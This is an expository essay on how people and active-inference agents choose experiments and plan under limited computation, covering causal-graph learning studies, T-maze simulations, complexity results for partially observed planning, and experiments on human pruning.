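Suppose a computer chip has three components and two possible causal graphs. In the first, A turns on B and B turns on C. In the second, A turns on both B and C directly. Each link works 80 per cent of the time, and nothing comes on by itself. Activating A could set off every link in either graph, so it gets the top score of 1, while B scores 0.5. But activating A will probably turn on both B and C whichever graph is right, so its expected information gain is only 0.12 bits. The expected gain from activating B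 is 0.61 bits, because C can follow only in the first graph.

In the first experiment, 105 people recruited online each saw 27 such pairs of wiring diagrams. They could activate components one at a time, and could win a bonus of up to a dollar that shrank by ten cents with every test. They chose the right diagram 87 per cent of the time, after 1.56 tests on average. A weighted mixture of the two strategies could explain which component they tried first, but neither strategy alone could. The weights varied smoothly from person to person, and people who gave more weight to information gain were more accurate.

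The number of graphs cannot explain why people fell short of the ideal here, since they had only two to consider and both were on the screen. Positive testing is less work because it doesn't require imagining each outcome and what one would conclude from it. It also reduces accuracy only a little. In simulations of these problems, an ideal learner who chose one test by positive testing was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when choosing by information gain.

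Coenen and her colleagues then gave half of a new group of 122 people 20 practice problems on which one positive test would lead to the right answer only 62 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for information gain. The other half practised on problems where the two strategies did about equally well. When both halves moved on to problems from the first experiment, those who had practised on problems where positive testing did worse relied considerably more on information gain. In another experiment in *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), time pressure pushed people back towards positive testing. This is what resource-rational analysis would predict, as people seem to make the effort to choose the better test when it is worthwhile.

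### One link at a time

Real learners rarely have two diagrams on a screen. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one beam at a time while the rest keeps them afloat. Bramley and colleagues turned this into a model of how people learn causes. The learner holds a single graph in mind, not a distribution over all of them, and revises it as follows:

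1. Add the latest result to those remembered since the graph last changed.
2. Take one pair of variables and reconsider whether it has an arrow forwards, backwards or not at all, assuming that the rest of the graph is right.
3. Repeat this for a few pairs, then stop.
4. If the graph has changed, forget the remembered results and start collecting again.

Seven variables make 21 pairs, so a full pass over the graph takes 63 comparisons instead of more than a billion. The learner chooses tests in the same narrow way, picking the intervention that would be most informative about one link, the effects of one variable, or whether the current graph is better than one with no links.

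In one experiment, 120 people tested devices with three or four components, shown as plain grey circles. The links between components worked 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and components also came on by chance. After each of six or eight tests, people drew their best guess at the whole graph, with no record of their previous drawing. They judged roughly 55 per cent of the pairs of components correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing.

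People changed their drawings much less from one test to the next than they would have under Bayesian sampling. With four components, they changed an average of 1.7 links at a time, whereas a learner who sampled a new graph from the posterior after every test would have changed 2.9. People who scored clearly above chance changed fewer links than the rest, so the small changes do not seem to come from carelessness.

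In another experiment with 111 students, people's predictions of what a test would do matched their latest drawing slightly better than an average over all graphs. When the students explained their tests, most began by asking what one component did. After that, they most often said they were checking a particular link. Their most common mistake was adding a direct link between the two ends of a simple chain, as in the baby example, which 17 of the 111 did. Under the model, this can happen because someone who considers the link from the light to the baby before noticing that the dog wakes the baby has no reason to keep the dog quiet.

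Over these two experiments and an earlier one, with 370 people in all, the one-link model fitted the drawings best overall. Person by person the picture is messier:

| Model that fitted best | People |
|---|---|
| Keep the graph until a surprise, then draw a new one from the full posterior | 102 |
| Change one link at a time to fit recent results | 85 |
| Draw an arrow from whatever was switched on to whatever followed | 80 |
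| Change links at random | 70 |
| Exact Bayesian inference, with some noise | fewer than 30 |

These counts are rough, because the fitting procedure often misclassified simulated one-link learners as random ones. The largest group counts against any claim that people cannot handle the whole space of graphs. Drawing from the full posterior is possible with 25 or 543 graphs and becomes implausible only with many more. An experiment with six or seven components would separate the models better, and the groups that depend on the full posterior should shrink.

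The one-link model also only partly approximates Bayesian inference. With a long enough search it would produce samples from a posterior, but that posterior would be based only on the results since the last change. Older results affect the search only through the graph it starts from, and the influence of that graph fades as the search goes on. So a one-link learner who thought for longer would lose more of the old evidence, whereas in the sampling models of the Linda problem, more thinking brings people closer to the right answer.

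### Watching someone else's experiments

Psychologists often study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Preschool children readily learn that the machine needs two objects together, but adults have done surprisingly badly at this and tend to assume that any one of the right objects is enough. The adults in those studies only watched. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults would do better if they chose the tests themselves.

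Each of 306 adults faced four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could turn on a machine. For half of the participants any nexiom was enough, and for the other half all of them had to be present. A third of the participants tested whatever combinations they liked. Another third watched the tests of a partner from the first group. The rest proposed their own tests, but then saw the outcomes of a partner's. With the "all" rule, they did as follows:

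| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw a partner's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

A perfect Bayesian would learn as much from watching a test as from performing it, because the likelihoods are the same. Bayes' rule therefore can't explain the gap between the first two groups unless they began with different priors over the machine's rules. The gap fits the one-link model better, because people who consider only a few possibilities at a time learn more from tests of those possibilities than from a partner's tests, which address the possibilities the partner is considering. The third group's very low score may partly reflect confusion about which test produced which outcome.

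People who chose their own tests made 9.6 of them on average with the "all" rule and 6.4 with the "any" rule. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the greater ambiguity of "all" rules, but much of the difference seems to come from which tests people run first. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Suppose that objects A and B are the nexioms. With the "any" rule, testing each object by itself eliminates every hypothesis but the right one. With the "all" rule, the machine stays off all four times and 13 hypotheses remain. Testing the four possible groups of three objects instead leaves only the right hypothesis with the "all" rule, but many with the "any" rule. A learner with no preference between the rules would therefore find them about equally hard. People tend to begin with single objects, which makes sense if most causes in their experience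 work alone.

Starting with a single object loses little information at first. It gains 0.86 bits, while the most informative opening test, a pair of objects, gains almost exactly 1 bit by dividing the 32 hypotheses into 15 and 17. The participants also had a harder task than the ideal learner. They heard about the two possible rules only after they had finished testing, so those who found the "all" rule had to think of it themselves.

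Samiei and colleagues gave the same game to six language models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which such models reliably learned "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, as adults tend to. Most of the six were still much worse at the "all" rule, but GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, found both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 games (92 per cent). Of the adults who chose their own tests, 67 per cent did so. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the "top" humans, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

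### Three balls and 81 rules

People's shortcuts save computation by ignoring most possibilities. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, try to keep the full calculation but greatly reduce the computation it needs. Their simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls, each red, green or blue. It can look at only one ball at a time, and at each step it can name a colour and learn whether that was correct. The correct colour depends on the middle ball. If the middle ball is green, the answer is green; if it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball; and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball. The agent knows how the game works except for this rule.

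The agent chooses actions by expected free energy, and the new element is a term for the information it expects to gain about which rule is true. Fitting every candidate rule separately to the results would be slow, so Friston and colleagues use a shortcut called Bayesian model reduction. The agent fits one broad model, then works out how well each narrower version would have done from the broad model's prior and posterior alone:

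P(data | narrow) / P(data | broad) = average over the broad posterior of (narrow prior / broad prior)

In the example of the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, a broad model that spreads its prior evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1 has a prior density of 1 everywhere. After the tosses, the posterior density is 8.2 at a chance of 0.6, 1.1 at 0.5 and 0.0025 at 0.4. Because the prior density is 1, these are also the ratios in the formula. A model that fixes the chance at 0.6 would have predicted the tosses 8.2 times as well as the broad model, and one that fixes it at 0.4 would have predicted them about 1/400 as well. A single posterior is enough to score every candidate without going back to the tosses.

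To judge a possible action, the agent adds the result it expects to its running counts and checks how much the rules' scores would shift. When the odds on the leading rule pass e¹⁶ (about nine million to one), it adopts that rule and starts playing to win.

Friston and colleagues simulated 64 games with different random deals and repeated them with some or all of the information-seeking terms removed. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

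| What the agent sought information about | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, probabilities and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Colours only | 28.5 | 89 |
| Nothing | Not found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

Curiosity clearly helped, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new term, because the middle row removes two terms at once. The only evidence about the new term alone is one game in which the agent without it was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials. The agent wasn't especially quick either. It most often needed about 14 trials to single out one rule from 81, whereas a perfect learner would need at least four, since each trial can at best reveal which of three colours is correct. In one game it also adopted a wrong rule after six trials, which would almost never happen if its odds of nine million to one were accurate.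 The odds were probably inaccurate because the agent learns from a blend of all the rules and scores each one afterwards.

The shortcut reduces the computation needed to score each model, but not the number of models to score. At a millionth of a second each, scoring every graph of seven variables would take 19 minutes for each imagined result. The agent avoids this because Friston and colleagues gave it only 81 rules. If every combination of ball colours, gaze and answer could independently be right or wrong, there would be 2⁴³² rules. Requiring exactly one right combination of gaze and answer for each deal of the balls leaves about 3 × 10³². Also requiring the answer to match one of the balls leaves 7.6 trillion. Finally, assuming that the colour of one particular ball always determines which ball to match leaves 81 (three choices of that ball times 27 ways to assign the matches), a few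 of which are duplicates.

A program can generate this list automatically from the structure of the game, but the researchers chose the assumptions and knew the answer. They mention rules outside the list, such as one that applies only when the agent is looking at its starting point. If the game used such a rule, the agent would be like the learner who considered only 0.4 and 0.9 for the coin. Even with well-chosen experiments, it could only choose between wrong answers. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent has already learned everything about the game except the rule, and that their method solves only a small part of the larger problem.

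### What infants may already know

Perhaps evolution supplied the missing assumptions. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) argues that learners need "core knowledge", meaning expectations that hold in any world they could be born into. Developmental psychologists have described at least seven core knowledge systems in human infants, covering objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. One such expectation is that objects affect each other only by contact, while agents can act on each other from a distance.

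An expectation like that can shrink the search. Suppose seven objects stand in a row and each can affect only its neighbours. The six neighbouring pairs have three options each, so the number of graphs falls from over a billion to 3⁶, or 729. The number still grows as objects are added, though more slowly, and twenty objects in a row would again have over a billion graphs. But a learner could now settle each link almost separately, by holding the other objects still and testing two neighbours. The one-link method that people seem to use would work well in such a world, which makes core knowledge and local search more convincing together than either is alone.

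The direct evidence that core knowledge speeds up learning is weaker. Da Costa and colleagues describe a program that learned simplified Atari games about as quickly as people do. It searched for code that could have produced each game. In follow-up work, adding core knowledge made its progress more like a person's. They acknowledge that the first version drew its hypotheses from the same code that generated the games, an advantage infants don't have. Core knowledge also provides little guidance about some systems that people can learn about, such as Bramley's grey circles, which had no story or physical form. And because the proposal is a research plan, it doesn't include an estimate of how much the seven systems together would narrow a realistic search.

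Any assumption strong enough to narrow the search can also exclude the truth. Adults expect one object to be enough to activate a machine, which helps them with most machines but hinders them with a blicket detector that needs two. Preschoolers, whose expectations are weaker, do better with that detector. Da Costa and colleagues write that if two things seem to interact at a distance, a learner can be certain that at least one of them is an agent. But magnets act at a distance without being agents, so a learner who was certain of this rule could never understand them. According to Aristotle, the philosopher Thales thought that magnets had souls because they move iron.

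## Planning several moves ahead: the cost of active inference

An animal looking for food has to choose a series of actions, whereas a person testing a light and a dog can choose one experiment at a time. Some of the animal's actions are useful only because of what they let it do next. In active inference, an agent scores each course of action by its expected free energy, which counts both the value of the likely outcomes and the information they bring. The score takes more computation the further ahead the agent looks.

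### Adding value and information

Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, write expected free energy as a cost that the agent tries to minimise. It is easier to follow with the sign reversed, so that higher is better:

score = expected value of log P(o) + expected information gain

Here o is an outcome, and P(o) is a preference written as if it were a probability. An agent that likes food and dislikes shocks gives food a high P and shocks a low one, however likely it thinks each is. The second term is the measure used for choosing experiments, but it uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69. This is only one version of the score. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, points out that the free energy principle does not fix a precise definition, and shows how an agent could plan without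 expected free energy.

The standard example is a rat in a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms contains food and the other gives a shock, with equal probability either way round. At the bottom of the T, a cue shows where the food is. The rat has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it has entered. Suppose that food is worth 2, a shock −4 and everything else 0. (The gap of 6 means that P is about 400 times as high for food as for a shock.)

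| First move | Expected value | Expected information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter an upper arm | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| Visit the cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Going to the cue is the best choice even if the rat looks only one move ahead, because if it entered an arm instead, it would get a shock half the time. *Active Inference* (2026) uses a similar maze and explains the result by the one bit of information that the cue provides. That can't be the whole explanation here, because entering an arm also reveals where the food is.

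A rat that looks two moves ahead can add the food it will get after seeing the cue, for a total of 0.69 + 2 = 2.69. If the cue is unpleasant and this subtracts 1 from its score, the cue alone scores −0.31, so a rat that looks only one move ahead stays in the centre. The two-move plan still scores 1.69. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues found this pattern in simulations in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020). The rat that looked only one move ahead avoided every shock but never got any food.

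### Does the rat have to value information?

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested planning without the information term. In 200 runs of a T-maze, an agent with the term always visited the cue and found the reward. Two agents without it never visited the cue, and found the reward about half the time. Nuijten and colleagues conclude from this and a second maze that the term is necessary for reliable information-seeking.

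This is true of an agent that compares fixed sequences of actions. In the example above, "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each have an expected value of −1, so without the information term the rat would do better to stay where it is. But the plan "cue, then whichever arm it shows" has an expected value of 2 even without that term, so a rat that could plan how to respond to the cue would visit it just to get the food.

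Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, show how much reactions matter. In their maze a cue reveals which of two places is the goal, but the agent then lands somewhere at random, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. An agent that scored fixed sequences achieved the best outcome in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for a tree search that planned reactions and 98 per cent for their own method. When they altered their method so that later moves could not depend on what the agent found, it still visited the cue every time but achieved the best outcome only once in 100 runs. (The size of the gap depends on the settings. In a nearly identical maze, Nuijten and colleagues had reported 61 per cent for fixed sequences.)

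An agent that planned reactions but had no information term never visited the cue in this maze. However, its planned moves could depend on where the goal was whether or not it had visited the cue, so it planned as if it would learn the goal's location anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent with a realistic view of its own future knowledge needs a separate reward for information.

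In a third test, an agent that could see only the nine squares around it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time with or without the information term, because it came across what it needed on the way. The best argument for the term may be that it saves computation. With the term, a rat that plans only one move ahead goes to the cue without having worked out what the cue is for. But this stops working once the penalty for visiting the cue exceeds 0.69.

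### A million plans, or ten trillion branches

With four possible actions, there are 4¹⁰ fixed sequences of ten moves, or about a million, and 4²⁰ of twenty, or about a trillion. If the agent also plans for five possible observations after each action, every step multiplies the number of branches by 20, so ten steps give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. At a millionth of a second per branch, going through them would take about four months.

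Tree search already takes far less computation than comparing every complete plan. Before its tenth move, the agent could have seen any of 5⁹ series of observations. Counting the earlier moves too, it might have to choose in any of 2.4 million situations. A complete plan gives an action for each, so the number of complete plans has nearly 1.5 million digits. Tree search avoids listing them by working backwards. It finds the best last move in each situation, then the best move before that, and so on.

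Storing beliefs about the future can be as demanding as searching through possible futures. Nuijten and colleagues needed 180,256 numbers to represent an agent's beliefs about four moves in a maze with five locations. By the same formula, ten moves would require about ten trillion.

### The complexity of planning under partial observation

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, established how hard it is to find the plan with the highest expected reward. The answer depends on how much of the world's state the agent can observe. (Efficient methods already existed for an agent that observes everything.)

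| What the agent observes | Cost of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| Everything | Polynomial |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |

Planning is easier for an agent that observes nothing than for one that observes only part of its situation. The blind agent's plan is a single sequence of actions, which is short enough to write down and check. An agent with partial observations needs a plan that covers every series of observations it might make, and writing one out can take exponentially long.

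PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete problems, are probably harder than anything in NP. Many of them are like asking whether a player in a game has a move that, whatever happens next, leaves another move that wins whatever happens after that.

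These results concern reward, but minimising expected free energy exactly would be at least as hard. If the preferences were so strong that the information term never affected the choice, an exact method would also solve the older reward problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent with limited time and memory most likely cannot always act optimally, even if it can do unlimited computation beforehand. This limits how much learned shortcuts can help, though they seemed the best way to reduce the computation needed for diagnosis. Restricting the agent to plans small enough to store does not make the problem easy either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected reward of one given small plan is hard, and finding the best small plan is harder still.

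These results, like the earlier ones on Bayesian networks, concern the worst cases, so a theory of planning has to explain what keeps ordinary cases manageable.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to score a random sample of plans, as the game-playing program *AXIOM* does. This works well if many plans are good. If one plan in a hundred succeeds, a thousand random draws will almost certainly include a successful one, but if only one in a million does, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Sampling is therefore poorly suited to problems that need one particular series of steps, such as opening a combination lock.

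Friston and colleagues instead search the tree of possibilities and prune its unpromising branches. Their agent stops following a branch when the probability of an outcome, or of the agent choosing an action, falls below 1/16. It therefore ignores the consequences of rare events, however serious. It also has to judge an action before exploring what comes after it. Suppose that visiting the cue loses 4 points, food gains 10 and a shock loses 20. On immediate scores alone, the rat would visit the cue with a probability of about 3 per cent, so it would prune that branch, even though going to the cue and then to the food scores 6.69.

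A shorter search can succeed if the agent has a good sense of which positions are promising. In another simulation, Friston and colleagues had a rat cross a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave shocks, to reach a target eight moves away. The rat got stuck behind a barrier of shocks when it looked up to three moves ahead, but found the shortest way round when it looked four ahead. With five possible actions, that meant considering at most 625 sequences at a time, instead of 390,625 for all eight moves. The shorter search worked because the rat preferred squares closer to the target. That preference would have misled it in a maze where the only route began with a long detour.

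Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, avoid searching the tree. For each time step, their agent keeps a small set of beliefs about the state before an action, the action and the state after it. Neighbouring steps then exchange summaries, called messages, until their beliefs agree. The amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of moves, but it grows with the square of the number of states, because each step links every state to every possible next state. With four actions, a thousand states need about 4 million entries per step and a million states need about 4 trillion. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to produce a million states, so computation now grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe the world rather than with the length of the plan. Nuijten and Lukashchuk acknowledge this and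 say they do not yet know what some parts of their network compute.

Another limitation of this method is that its beliefs link each action to the agent's current state, not to everything the agent has observed. An agent that is unsure of its state can't follow such a plan exactly. The method saves computation partly by solving an easier problem, in which the agent will know its state when it acts.

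Nuijten and Lukashchuk conclude that large problems need a hierarchy, and Rangarajan and Rao have built one. Their agent first learns a successor representation, a table of how often it can expect to visit each place from any starting place, with later visits counting for less. Suppose three places lie in a row, the agent moves along the row and stays at the end, and each step of delay reduces a visit's weight by 10 per cent. The weighted number of visits to the last place is then 8.1 starting from the first place, 9 from the second and 10 from the last. If food is there, the agent can find it by always moving to the place with the higher number. If someone moves the food, the agent can keep the table and only has to recalculate the value of each place.

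The agent then groups places that lead easily to one another. In a building, these groups are usually rooms. The agent learns a route from each room to the next, so it can plan from room to room instead of step by step. Rangarajan and Rao compared it with a version that had a successor representation but didn't group places into rooms.

| Task | With hierarchy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Roll a weak car back and forth to climb a hill | 8 planning steps | 105 planning steps |
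| Cross a U-shaped maze | 4 planning steps | 135 planning steps |
| Reach goals in a medium maze | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reach goals in a large maze | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

These are large improvements, though the step counts don't include learning the rooms and routes. The agent may also miss the best route, because it always leaves a room by a way it has already learned. Rangarajan and Rao chose the number of groups by hand. When the agent's sense of its position was wrong 80 per cent of the time, the groups broke up and the agent got stuck or went in circles.

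More importantly, the agent could observe its exact location in all four of these tasks. Planning with full observation takes only polynomial time, and expected free energy then reduces to expected reward. In the main task with uncertainty, the agent sensibly took a longer route to avoid a room where its senses were unreliable. This is easier than deciding to visit a cue and planning what to do after each possible observation. The hierarchy makes long plans computationally feasible, but it doesn't yet deal with what makes planning under partial observation so hard.

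### How people prune

In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues studied pruning in people. Their participants learned to move between six states, with two possible moves from each, and every move won or lost a known amount of money. They then planned up to eight moves ahead, which meant choosing among as many as 256 sequences. Some of the best sequences included a large loss that later gains more than repaid. For example, losing 70 and then winning 140 is better than winning 20 twice.

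People tended to miss these sequences. Their choices fitted well with a model that was more likely to stop searching after a large loss than after other outcomes. They kept pruning even when it cost them money, and those with more symptoms of low mood, though not clinically depressed, pruned more. This closely resembles the rat that never considers what lies beyond an unpleasant cue. But Huys and colleagues interpreted the pruning as a reflex, whereas a planner that was sensibly saving effort would prune less when pruning cost more money.

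In a 2015 follow-up, Huys and colleagues found that people also divided long sequences into shorter ones and reused earlier solutions. This resembles Rangarajan and Rao's learned routes and has the same weakness, because joining good short sequences may not produce the best long one.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a harder problem, a game in which two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. Their model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It explores the most promising moves first, discards poor ones and sometimes omits a feature. The model predicted people's moves, response times and eye movements. According to its estimates, players looked further ahead as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. Nobody can observe planning depth directly, but the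 agreement between several kinds of data makes the estimates more believable.

People also adjust how far they plan. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues tracked people's planning by having them click on a map to reveal the rewards along possible routes. People mostly followed promising routes first and stopped when they had found a good one, much as resource-rational analysis predicts, but they were more inclined than the ideal planner to work forwards from the start. Mattia Eluchans and colleagues reported in 2025 that people solving puzzles with several subgoals tended to plan about as many subgoals ahead as each puzzle required.

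### Planning with hidden information

These experiments provide little evidence about the information term, because the board game hides nothing and the six states were familiar. Marta Kryven and colleagues (2024) came closer to the rat's problem by having people search mazes for a hidden exit, choosing which rooms to look into. The model that best explained people's departures from the ideal was a planner with a limited horizon, which maximised expected value and had no separate term for information.

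Other experiments give the information term some support. In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the less familiar of two gambles more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. A planner interested only in reward would do this too, because it can use what it learns only if it has more choices to make. But in 2016 Daniel Bennett and colleagues found that people would give up some of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, even though they couldn't use the information. Expected reward alone can't explain that. An agent that values information for its own sake would behave this way, but so would someone who dislikes suspense. A better test would separately vary how many bits people could learn and how likely the news was to be good, since only the first should affect the information term.

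### A cheap version or a different procedure?

Human planning in the board game looks like a reduced version of a full search. With more time, van Opheusden's model would explore more of the tree and get closer to the best move, and its limits predict which mistakes people make. It therefore meets both conditions that a defender of the sampling models could set for an approximation. The pruning that Huys and colleagues found meets only the second condition. If people cut a branch because it begins with a loss, thinking longer about the remaining branches will not restore it.

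The full calculation in active inference works out how the agent's beliefs would change with every observation it might make, and adds together value and information at each step. In the human experiments, people searched a few promising paths, judged positions by simple features and reused routes they knew. They may give information some weight of its own, but nobody has shown that they combine it with value in the way the formula requires. On this evidence, human planning is a separate procedure that borrows parts of the full calculation, rather than a version of it that needs less computation.

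Pruning and hierarchies are now part of active inference, so evidence that people use them gives the theory some support. But it doesn't favor active inference over ordinary reward-seeking planners, which use the same devices. The distinctive claim of active inference is that people will give up other goods for information at a fixed rate, and the experiments on pruning and planning depth didn't test that.
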